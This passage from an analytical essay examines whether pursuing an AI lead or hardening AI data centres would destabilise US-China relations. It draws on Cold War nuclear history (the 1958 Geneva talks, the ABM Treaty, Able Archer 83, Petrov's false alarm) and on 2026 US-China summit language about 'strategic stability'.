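Supporters of escalation dominance expect a rival with no prospect of winning to stop trying. Critics reply that this depends on what the rival thinks the lead is for. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Amodei argued that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". To many Americans, 1991 was the year the Cold War ended, but to China's leaders it was the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up.

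American participants in policy exercises have reacted to the prospect of falling behind much as the critics fear Beijing would. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. The participants' reaction is a reason to doubt that governments would take a rival's decisive lead calmly, although an exercise cannot show what a real cabinet would do, and they were not Chinese officials.

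The Soviet Union did not attack to escape the American nuclear lead of the early 1950s, but it kept competing, and within two decades the lead had largely gone. Supporters of an AI lead can argue that twenty years without a war is a good result. But the Soviet Union was able to catch up in that time, whereas the case for an AI lead usually assumes that the leader will stay ahead. A rival that expects to be locked out for good has less reason to wait than one that expects to catch up.

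Gwern, in *Winning Arms Races*, asks what the leader would do with a short lead once China had started racing in response. It could hack Chinese AI programmes, seek approval for air strikes on the Chinese mainland, license its systems to China to placate it, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. The first two are acts of war or close to it, and the last two let the lead shrink. Rendall and colleagues make a related objection to Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to use its advantage to negotiate an international safety regime. For this to work, China would first have to refrain from attacking while the United States developed superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting the regime, or disarm it without unbearable losses.

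Export controls are the best answer supporters of a lead have, because they help preserve the lead without an attack. They can also frighten a rival, but they leave its existing forces intact. Much therefore depends on whether the leader's AI seems likely to threaten the rival's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect those forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, a country that is far behind could still deter an attack. But Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to strike in a crisis.

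The leader can also choose, to some extent, how to present its lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports Amodei on export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely. A government could restrict chip sales without declaring that it seeks lasting dominance. China would still object to the restrictions, but it would have fewer American statements to cite as evidence that dominance was their purpose.

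Moving faster might also limit the harm from this fear by shortening the time it lasts. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating development could improve stability, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition invites disaster. Kreps's argument is strongest if the arrival of AGI would make clear what capabilities each rival has. If it would instead begin the period of fastest change, as Aschenbrenner expected, moving faster would bring the most frightening years sooner and leave governments less time to prepare.

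### Whether resilience looks defensive from outside

Suppose the United States moves its most important AI computing to several dozen sites, puts some of it underground and surrounds the rest with air defences. American officials say they want to be able to survive an attack. Chinese analysts see that China could no longer interrupt an American bid for superintelligence, and may conclude that the United States is preparing to race while protected from attack. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that the RAND strategy ignores this possibility and assumes that China shares RAND's conception of strategic stability. The report offers no evidence of how Chinese officials would react, but the spiral model predicts the same reaction, so the objection does not depend on the report's reliability.

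Defenders of resilience can appeal to Schelling's argument that each side should be glad that the other has hidden submarines. Mazarr also thinks there is no sudden breakout for the defences to protect, and his plan includes promises and cooperation that would show what the defences were for.

But Schelling's submarines were useless for a first strike, whereas a protected data centre can keep training the system that the rival fears. The data centre resembles the missile shield in the earlier example, which was far more useful to a country that struck first.

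Some forms of resilience largely or entirely avoid this problem. Hardening hospitals, water supplies and power grids against cyberattack does little to speed up AI research. It can still worry a rival that relies on being able to retaliate against those systems, but it does not shelter a bid for superintelligence. Advocates of resilience do not always make this distinction. Jackson's July 2026 RAND paper presents resilience as a way to build national advantage in a world shaped by AI risk. An official in Beijing who read it would have reason to doubt that resilience was purely defensive.

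Concealment is harder to defend, because if both countries hid and dispersed their data centres, neither could easily confirm that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman count on large data centres being easy to see, while Mazarr includes hiding and dispersing them in his list of protective measures. Each country could instead harden sites that the other already knows about and can count, much as arms-control treaties counted missile silos. This would make restraint easier to verify but give up some protection, since a known site is easier to hit. Katzke and Futerman also point out that the strictest security against spies would probably concentrate a project in one place and leave it open to a single attack.

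Supporters of a lead have less need to worry about how rivals see their measures. Aschenbrenner wanted much stronger security at American AI laboratories mainly to stop China from stealing their work, so it did not matter whether the measures looked defensive. Dodge and Hochberg think China is already doing everything it can to get ahead, in which case alarming it further would do little harm. Rendall and colleagues, however, think China is not yet racing to superintelligence but might feel compelled to start if it became convinced that the United States was.

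## Whether the United States and the Soviet Union ever agreed on what was stable

MAIM's red lines and Mazarr's reassurances would both work better if rivals agreed on what counts as a threat. The United States and the Soviet Union tried for more than thirty years to reach such an agreement about nuclear weapons. Their delegations met in Geneva in 1958 but could not settle an agenda. In 1990 they issued a joint statement on strategic stability. They avoided nuclear war throughout, even when they disagreed most.

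### The Geneva conference on surprise attack

William Foster, the chief American delegate in 1958, treated surprise attack as a technical problem. In broadcasts that the CIA (1958) monitored, Soviet-bloc radio commentators complained that he called the meeting a conference of technical experts and ignored disarmament. They also objected that he spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack and would not say "preventing".

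The two words corresponded to different remedies. The Americans wanted inspectors to reduce the danger while both sides kept their weapons and their disputes stayed unresolved. The Soviet delegation wanted to discuss the weapons and the disputes. After more than five weeks of deadlock, the conference adjourned without a date to resume. The N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported that, as the talks ended, Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, accused the West of turning them into "a means of preparing a surprise attack". He said the control posts the West wanted on Soviet soil would gather military information.

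The accusation was useful propaganda, but it was also partly reasonable. The Soviet Union had few long-range weapons in 1958, and keeping their locations secret helped protect them. An inspector who could confirm that Soviet bombers were not about to take off could also tell American planners where to aim. Soviet officials could therefore fear a first strike as much as the Americans did and still reject the inspections the Americans proposed.

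### Missile defence, from Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

In June 1967, President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. According to the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified records, Robert McNamara argued to a "bemused" Kosygin over lunch that missile defences were destabilising. Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that Kosygin was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and that he thought the Americans were taking a commercial approach to the problem. Johnson replied that Kosygin had misunderstood, and said he wanted talks that would cover offensive weapons too.

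The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes the Soviet reaction to unfamiliarity. Nuclear doctrine was the Soviet military's responsibility, so the party's leaders had probably never heard a detailed account of how defences affect offensive forces. But Kosygin had already discussed the subject with the British that year. According to a record at the National Security Archive, he said he fully understood the view that one side's defences stimulate the other to build more offensive weapons. He rejected the conclusion, arguing that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would be neutralised and mankind could live in peace. In a fuller British record, also held there, he calls the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asks what kind of philosophy concerns itself with killing people as cheaply as possible.

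So Kosygin could state the argument accurately but disagreed with it. The weak point in his reply is the word "perfect", because nobody could build a shield that would stop everything, and a partial shield is most useful to the side that strikes first.

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 launchers at each. According to the Foreign Service Journal, the Soviets "were convinced" by then of the need to limit defences. Some probably were, since the Soviet participants in one Soviet-American meeting proposed an agenda, now at the National Security Archive, that included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin".

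The treaty proves that both governments preferred mutual limits to a race in defences, but not that they had the same reason. A government could have signed because it accepted McNamara's theory, because it expected the other side's shield to work better than its own, or because it wanted to spend the money on something else. American officials also had motives besides McNamara's theory. In 1972 they doubted that Congress would pay for a race in defences, and they knew that the United States could not compete in numbers of offensive missiles until 1978. American opponents of missile defence did not always argue from mutual vulnerability either. One argument against a shield at the White House in January 1967 was that the United States could destroy China's first missiles on the ground if they seemed about to be launched.

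The two governments' actions when their circumstances changed are a better test of what they believed. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, and Soviet leaders now made McNamara's argument against missile defense. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes their fear that accurate new American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet force and the shield would stop the rest. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said the threat was "clear almost to the point of being primitive". In 1999 the American and Russian governments still called the ABM Treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1999). The United States left the treaty three years later despite Russian objections.

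In 1967 the Soviet Union was already building missile defences around its capital, and the United States wanted limits. In 1983 and 2002 the United States wanted defences and Moscow objected. Each time, the government that considered missile defence destabilising was the one facing the other's defences. Self-interest explains this pattern better than a lasting common doctrine does, although a government may sincerely believe a theory that suits it.

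### The dispute over Soviet doctrine

After 1972 the Soviet Union kept building large land-based missiles with several warheads each, which were well suited to destroying American missiles in their silos. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, argued in a 1977 essay, *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*, that Soviet generals had never accepted mutual deterrence. He believed they planned to win a nuclear war by striking first, outnumbering the enemy, aiming at its weapons and protecting their own population.

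Pipes had led one panel of Team B, a group of outside experts whom the Ford administration asked in 1976 to reassess the Soviet threat. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with showing the CIA the dangers of mirror-imaging and of judging each Soviet weapons programme in isolation.

Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who had served on the American delegation to the arms talks, disagreed. Citing the Soviet General Staff's confidential journal, he argued in 1978 that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence as a fact since the late 1960s. Officers have to plan in case deterrence fails, so plans to win a war, which American officers also wrote, do not show that anyone thought the war worth starting.

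Pipes and Garthoff could both be largely right, because Pipes described what the Soviet military prepared to do and Garthoff described what the leaders wanted. A later CIA study, published by the National Security Archive (2025), supports Pipes's account of the military. Drawing on Warsaw Pact military writings, it found that Soviet doctrine had "a strong bias for preemption" and held that the first massed strike could win the war. A doctrine that favors preemption is dangerous even if the leaders dread war.

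### What Soviet officials said afterwards

Some of the evidence on what Soviet leaders wanted comes from interviews that the Pentagon contractor BDM conducted with former Soviet officials as the Soviet Union collapsed and in the years after. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records these interviews, including those with Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who had headed the General Staff, and General Andrian Danilevich, its chief adviser on nuclear doctrine. Hines compared the testimony with declassified American intelligence estimates. According to the History News Network's summary of the study, American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike.

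The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 command exercise in which officers told the Soviet leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of industrial capacity. They then asked Brezhnev to push a button. He "trembled", according to a general who was there, and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

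Vitalii Kataev, another interviewee, said that the accuracy of two American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, alarmed Soviet officials. They took the missiles as evidence that the United States planned to disarm the Soviet Union by destroying its missiles and command centres. Pipes drew much the same conclusion about American vulnerability from the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Interviewees also said that the Soviet defence industry was strong enough to supply weapons the armed forces had not requested, so some of what looked from Washington like a plan for victory was the result of industrial politics.

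These are memories, some of them twenty years old, from men who had reasons to present their side as peaceful. The Brezhnev story is more credible than most because it does not flatter him. But it shows only how he felt during an exercise about starting a nuclear war, and he might have acted differently if he had been warned of an attack.

### The 1990 Joint Statement

On 1 June 1990 the two governments agreed on what future arms talks should achieve. They committed to agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set "an appropriate relationship" between offensive and defensive weapons (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They would reduce the number of warheads on each missile, give priority to forces that could survive an attack, and exchange plans every year. They also accepted on-site inspection, the kind of access Kuznetsov had denounced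 as spying in 1958.

The 1990 agreement was close to what Wohlstetter and Schelling had recommended thirty years earlier. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense*, a Russian account, Savelyev (2023) traces the concept of strategic stability mainly to American studies. In *Strategic Stability Revisited*, also written from Moscow, Zolotarev (2017) takes the agreement to mean that neither side had a motive to strike first, because both understood that retaliation was inevitable and would do unacceptable damage.

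On missile defence, however, the phrase "an appropriate relationship" let each government keep its own opinion of what was appropriate. That difference of opinion later undid part of the agreement. The 1990 definition implied a ban on land-based missiles with more than one warhead, and a 1993 treaty, START II, would have imposed one. The treaty never took effect, and Russia renounced it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

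Podvig (2012), an analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, has a more basic objection. He observes that nuclear hawks and abolitionists alike endorse strategic stability, which usually means that each country is confident that no adversary can undermine its deterrent. He argues that this near-universal support has made the pursuit of stability "the single most serious obstacle" to nuclear disarmament. This could happen because the definition doesn't say how many warheads must survive an attack, so a government can defend almost any arsenal as the minimum that stability requires and condemn almost any new weapon its rival builds as destabilising. For the same reason, a government's signature on a statement endorsing strategic stability is weak evidence of what that government believes.

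### Operation RYAN

The events of 1983 are the best-known test of whether misperception alone could have started a nuclear war. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB before he became Soviet leader in November 1982, worried about an American first strike. But Miles quotes him telling the East German security chief in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Andropov thought it wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate" without fighting.

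The KGB and its allies tried to guard against being wrong about this with an operation called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In February 1983 the KGB began sending officers abroad a list of signs that the West might be about to strike. East German files show what the list came to include:

| Kind of sign | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military | Unusually full car parks at government offices; officials abruptly leaving dinners at the same time; extra maintenance of nuclear missiles |
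| Intelligence | More Western agents entering Warsaw Pact countries; embassies destroying documents in bulk |
| Civil defence | Large blood drives; inspections of fallout shelters; museums closing to move their collections |
| Economic | Transfers of major assets to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

Most of these things also happen for innocent reasons. The final list had 292 indicators. If each had a 1% chance of appearing innocently in a given week, about three would appear each week on average. The KGB also required its officers abroad to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain.

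Miles argues that RYAN could not have caused a panic in 1983 because it hardly existed yet. Scientists at a KGB research institute were still working on the computer system it was meant to be, and the intelligence services did not settle the list of signs until 1986. A month before the NATO exercise that supposedly set off the alarm, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, considered it a "burdensome waste of time". This is strong evidence that leaders did not rely on RYAN's assessments. Individual reports could still have alarmed someone in Moscow, since officers abroad were already collecting signs.

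### Able Archer 83

Every autumn NATO practised the procedures for releasing its nuclear weapons, in an exercise called Able Archer. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet troops crossed into West Germany on 4 November, using chemical weapons. NATO staffs then rehearsed nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and finally an all-out attack. The exercise ended on 11 November.

A British intelligence report of March 1984, which the National Security Archive quotes, says that NATO had substantially changed its message formats and procedures for going from conventional to nuclear war. For the first time, messages before the exercise also moved imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert. A Soviet officer listening in might reasonably have wondered why, because his own side had used an exercise in 1968 as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia.

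Some Soviet forces reacted. American signals intelligence indicated that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Space Daily's *NATO exercise in 1983 sparked Soviet fears of nuke strike* reports that air forces in East Germany and Poland were on heightened alert and that the Soviets flew extra reconnaissance missions. Some long-range missile bases also raised their readiness and held launch drills, although Akhromeev said there was no general alert.

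Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response to the Soviet alert. In January 1989, as he retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he asked in a memo what might have happened if the Americans had matched it. Two senior CIA officials called the Soviet alert "abnormally high" and agreed that another officer might have recommended a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences". Perroots held back partly because his information was incomplete. A press article at the National Security Archive recounts that a stand-down of Soviet aircraft had lasted a week before anyone flagged it.

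Perroots's memo prompted a new inquiry. An official estimate of May 1984 had found that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. After more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected that view in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or counterattack a NATO strike. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". The board called it an "especially grave error" to assume that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war. This is the mistake that drives Jervis's spiral. The board conceded that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

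The government released the review in October 2015, after what the National Security Archive (2015) calls a twelve-year fight. The Archive reported in November 2025 that the State Department had since removed fifteen pages from its official history, including the text of Perroots's memo.

### How close it came

Miles thinks the war scare is largely a myth. He traces most accounts of it to Gordievsky, who recalled seeing a telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram, and the documents Gordievsky smuggled out do not connect RYAN with Able Archer. The American reviewers in 1990 had plenty of Western evidence about Soviet fears but little Soviet evidence.

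Eastern European archives suggest there was less alarm. An East German military report described the exercise's scenario in advance and concluded that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about the exercise. A Soviet general, Gelii Batenin, said his colleagues monitored NATO's nuclear-release communications every hour and believed they would recognise a real order.

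The Soviet leadership also behaved calmly. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting on 2 September, the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. But at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member at the time, said the exercise never came up at the Politburo. Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983 but told the BDM interviewers that nobody had thought an attack likely.

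One of Miles's arguments is weaker. He says the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, which frightened people would not have done. But elsewhere he dates the exercise's nuclear phase to 7–11 November. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, summarising the 1990 review, says the raised readiness ended when the exercise did.

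The National Security Archive cites a Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984, in which a Colonel Levadov wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had come so close to real combat that it was difficult to tell training from preparation for a large attack. The analysis shows that this difficulty worried Soviet officers. However, it covers the whole year's exercises rather than any one of them, and writers in a military journal have their own reasons to urge vigilance.

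The documents show that some Soviet air units prepared to use nuclear weapons, but no available evidence shows that the political leadership considered a first strike. The Soviet military and KGB archives that might contain such evidence are mostly closed. On present evidence, the main danger was that local commanders would keep responding to each other's alerts until they created a real crisis for their governments. Perroots's decision therefore mattered even if the Politburo never noticed the exercise.

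The scare influenced Reagan whether or not it was real. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, notes that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare helped lead him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow.

Torigian also doubts that a familiar annual exercise was a severe test of stability, and thinks an earlier incident may reveal more. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles, which left at most 25 minutes to respond. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Miles says the General Staff accepted this at once, which he takes as proof that it did not expect an attack. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*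 says that Petrov broke protocol by not telling his superiors. If so, their calm is not evidence that they did not expect an attack. Even if Miles is right, the General Staff may have accepted Petrov's judgment because it trusted the Americans or only because it distrusted the satellites.

The timing of such an alarm matters as much as the officer who judges it. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the officer thinks the chance of an attack that night is one in a million, he should still put it at only about 0.1% after the alarm sounds. In a severe crisis, he might start at one in a hundred, and the same alarm should raise his estimate to 91%, far above the 57% at which striking became the better choice in the first payoff table.

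### A shared idea, shared fear or luck

The United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace before they shared an idea of stability, so peace cannot have depended on one. They had no such idea in 1958 or 1967, and in the 1980s, long after the ABM Treaty, Soviet doctrine still favoured a massive first strike. Agreement probably made the rivalry safer toward the end. It gave inspectors access and gave both sides a reason to move away from missiles with many warheads, which were attractive targets.

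Fear of nuclear war explains more of the record than agreement about stability does. Both sides felt it by the time of the Cuban crisis, and it did not depend on their agreeing about missile defence. In Moscow in 1988, Reagan and Gorbachev reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the text at Alpha History. Brezhnev appears to have felt this in 1972, while his generals were planning to win. Because each side had weapons that would survive an attack, Waltz's simple calculation held even for leaders who had never accepted Schelling's theory.

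Luck is harder to rule out than Miles's evidence might suggest. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through forty years without one would have been about 67%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 30%. Peace would not be surprising in the first case or very surprising in the second, so the outcome alone cannot show how safe the Cold War was. Fear probably kept leaders from choosing nuclear war, but no doctrine ensured that Petrov's alarm would come on a night when nobody in Moscow had much reason to believe it.

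## Whether China means the same thing by strategic stability

In May 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed at a summit to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but they issued no joint definition of the term. The American and Soviet governments had argued for three decades before they agreed on one. Chinese officials and scholars use the term in a narrow sense, close to Schelling's, that concerns nuclear forces. They also use it in a wider sense that covers the whole political relationship between two powers, which for China includes Taiwan.

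### Stability between unequal forces

On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. For about fifty years it kept a few hundred warheads at most, while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel describe this strategy, called assured retaliation, in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015). A state that relies on it wants enough of its weapons to survive an attack that it can still do damage no attacker would accept. It doesn't try to match the attacker's numbers or destroy the attacker's missiles.

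On this view, two very unequal forces can be stable. Suppose, for illustration, that China has 200 warheads and an American first strike would destroy 90% of them. Twenty survive, and if American missile defences can stop ten, the other ten reach their targets. That is probably enough to deter. But if the United States improves its defences until they can stop 30, none get through, and China would need 400 warheads for ten to reach their targets again. The example shows why a government that wants only to retaliate might double its arsenal, and why Chinese officials object so strongly to missile defence.

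Secrecy also helps protect a small force, so Chinese strategists have the same reason to distrust American requests for openness that Soviet officials had to reject Western inspectors in 1958.

Li Bin, a physicist and arms-control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American and Chinese analysts think about security differently. In *Understanding China's Nuclear Thinking* (2016), which he edited with Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, he writes that American analysts usually look for threats, meaning particular enemies with the means and the intention to do harm. Chinese analysts consider broader security challenges, which can include their own country's technological backwardness. A government that reasons this way may develop a weapon to avoid falling behind before it has decided what the weapon is for. An American analyst who assumes that every new weapon serves a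 war plan will then look for a plan that may not exist.

### Confidence that a war would stay conventional

Cunningham and Fravel studied Chinese views of escalation in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), using Chinese-language writings and interviews with members of China's strategic community. They found that Chinese strategists strongly doubted anyone could keep a nuclear war limited once it had started, but were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. American strategists tended to be more afraid that a conventional war would turn nuclear by accident, and more hopeful that a nuclear exchange could stay small.

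These beliefs could be dangerous together, even if each is harmless by itself, because Chinese commanders might take large conventional risks, believing that the nuclear threshold was far away. American forces might then bomb missile bases and command posts that also served China's nuclear forces, and China's leaders might take this as an attempt to disarm them. If an American president tried to end the war with a single nuclear strike, expecting a limited reply or none, he would be counting on restraint from a government whose strategists doubt that nuclear war can be kept limited. Cunningham and Fravel warn that this combination of beliefs could push a war quickly toward unlimited nuclear use.

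Articles and interviews may make Chinese thinking look more settled than it is, because the people who write or give them do not command China's missiles, and Chinese officers who publish on nuclear strategy can hardly contradict official policy. In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel expected China to keep its strategy of assured retaliation and to enlarge its force modestly. Official policy has stayed the same, but the force has grown more than they expected.

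### Why China is building more warheads

The US Defense Department estimated that China's stockpile of nuclear warheads was in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 by mid-2024, and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. The American stockpile is about 3,700. In 2021, independent analysts studying satellite photographs found roughly 300 new missile silos under construction in northern China.

Much of this fits assured retaliation. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of 300 silos would use up 600, even if some of the silos were empty. That is more than a third of the 1,550 warheads the United States could deploy under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. But missiles in silos at known locations are easier to destroy than missiles on trucks, so their owner has a reason to launch them as soon as it detects an attack. The Defense Department believes that China is preparing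 to do this. An American planner can reasonably conclude that China's force is becoming quicker to fire as well as harder to destroy.

Zhao argues instead, in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), that China's leaders have no precise military use for the additional warheads but believe a larger arsenal will make Washington take China more seriously and accept its rise. If he is right, the build-up serves stability in the wide, political sense, and the Americans are looking for a war plan behind an arsenal that China is building partly for status. Nobody outside the leadership can confirm this, because the leaders have not explained their reasons.

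In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It was the first Chinese statement of nuclear policy since China's nuclear build-up became public, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*. It reaffirmed no first use and a nuclear strategy of self-defence, but the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that it gave only a limited view of the reasons for the expansion. The new material was mostly about other technologies. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* describes an expanded focus on AI, cyberspace and outer space alongside the old principles.

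### What the United States will not say

If strategic stability between the United States and China rests on retaliation, each must be able to destroy the other's cities. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review made strategic stability with China a goal, but successive American administrations have declined to say publicly that they accept China's ability to destroy American cities. One reason is that Japan and other allies might then doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to defend them. Another is that Beijing might feel freer to use conventional force if it believed that Washington had ruled out a nuclear response.

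American cities are vulnerable to Chinese missiles whether or not a president admits it, so an admission would give away no military advantage. It would also give Chinese officials some evidence that the United States had stopped trying to escape that vulnerability. For years American policy came close to a tacit admission. In its missile-defence reviews of 2019 and 2022, the United States said it relied on nuclear deterrence, not its interceptors, against China's long-range missiles.

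President Trump has abandoned that position with Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would include weapons in orbit. China and Russia objected to the shield in a joint statement on global strategic stability in May 2025. They argued that it would upset the balance between offensive and defensive weapons and that it included plans to destroy missiles before launch, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. They also condemned the expansion of permanent military bases near other nuclear states. On AI, the statement noted a need for China and Russia to cooperate further with each other on military applications (Interfax, 2025).

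Russia and China repeated the complaint on 20 May 2026, six days after Xi Jinping and Trump had agreed on their new phrase. According to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* (2026), they called the shield "an obvious threat to strategic stability" and said that stability requires a link between offensive and defensive weapons. They also called preparations for disarming missile strikes highly destabilising. McNamara made the same case against missile defence in 1967.

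So Chinese officials understand the American concept and use it fluently when it helps them, as both governments did in the Cold War. It is harder to explain why China used the term "strategic stability" so differently with Trump.

### The phrase agreed in 2026

The phrase came from China. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi announced it in Beijing on 14 May as a "new vision" on which he and Trump had agreed. Ma (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability* that Beijing proposed the framework and that Trump's acceptance was a surprise, since adopting Chinese language usually hurts American politicians. Three days after Xi's announcement, the White House used the phrase in a fact sheet, which Davenport (2026) says in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*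 "echoed the Chinese formulation".

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) and the Chinese account differ in most of what surrounds the phrase:

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese account of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| What the relationship rests on | "Fairness and reciprocity" | Cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, "expectable peace" |
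| Taiwan | Not mentioned | The most important issue; mishandling it could lead to conflict |
| Trade | 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, two new boards | "Generally balanced and positive outcomes", without figures |
| American and Chinese nuclear forces | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row is the strangest because two nuclear powers agreed on strategic stability, yet neither official account mentioned either country's nuclear weapons or a first strike. Trump told reporters that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received a very positive response. But Davenport notes that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.

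Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, reports that Wang explained the phrase as respect for each side's "core interests" and development path, and for the three joint communiqués on which Washington and Beijing based their relations in the 1970s and 1980s. Liu concludes that the two governments meant different things, and calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington wanted economic calm, while Beijing wanted political caution, especially over Taiwan.

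It may be more accurate to say that China defined the phrase and the United States did not. "Fairness and reciprocity" are conditions for the relationship and do not explain what strategic stability is. Having offered no definition, American officials can still reject China's later, but until they propose one, China's is the only detailed definition in circulation. Competing definitions had already led some American analysts to avoid the term. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, used "strategic risks" instead for this reason.

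The American and Chinese texts moved closer when Xi visited Washington in September. The American fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), now based the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", as did the Chinese report in People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). "Respect" was the added word, and it probably came from Beijing, since Wang had stressed it in May. It may be little more than courtesy to an American reader, but to a Chinese official it can mean that Washington should stay out of what China considers its own affairs.

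In the same fact sheet, the United States credits its forward military presence with preserving a "Free and Open Indo-Pacific" since the Second World War. In its statement with Russia the year before, China listed bases near other nuclear states among the most immediate strategic threats. These opposing views on whether such deployments protect peace or endanger it are better evidence of a real disagreement than the different tone of the May texts, which could reflect the two leaders' need to please different audiences.

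Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to "map out an action plan" for building the relationship. Xi called the project unprecedented, said the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and asked for more coordination to keep AI under human control. bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan.

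The action plan could reveal more than the phrase itself, because its drafters would have to say which acts strategic stability rules out. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the day the two presidents met. Under the narrow definition, the rule bears on strategic stability only if the chips affect someone's reason to strike first, while under the Chinese definition it might count as competition beyond proper limits. Unless the action plan addresses such cases, both governments can keep endorsing strategic stability while accusing each other of violating it.

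### One shipment to Taiwan

An arms delivery is the act most likely to expose the difference. In May 2026 Trump had yet to sign an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, mostly air- and missile-defence interceptors. He said he was holding it back and that it depended on China.

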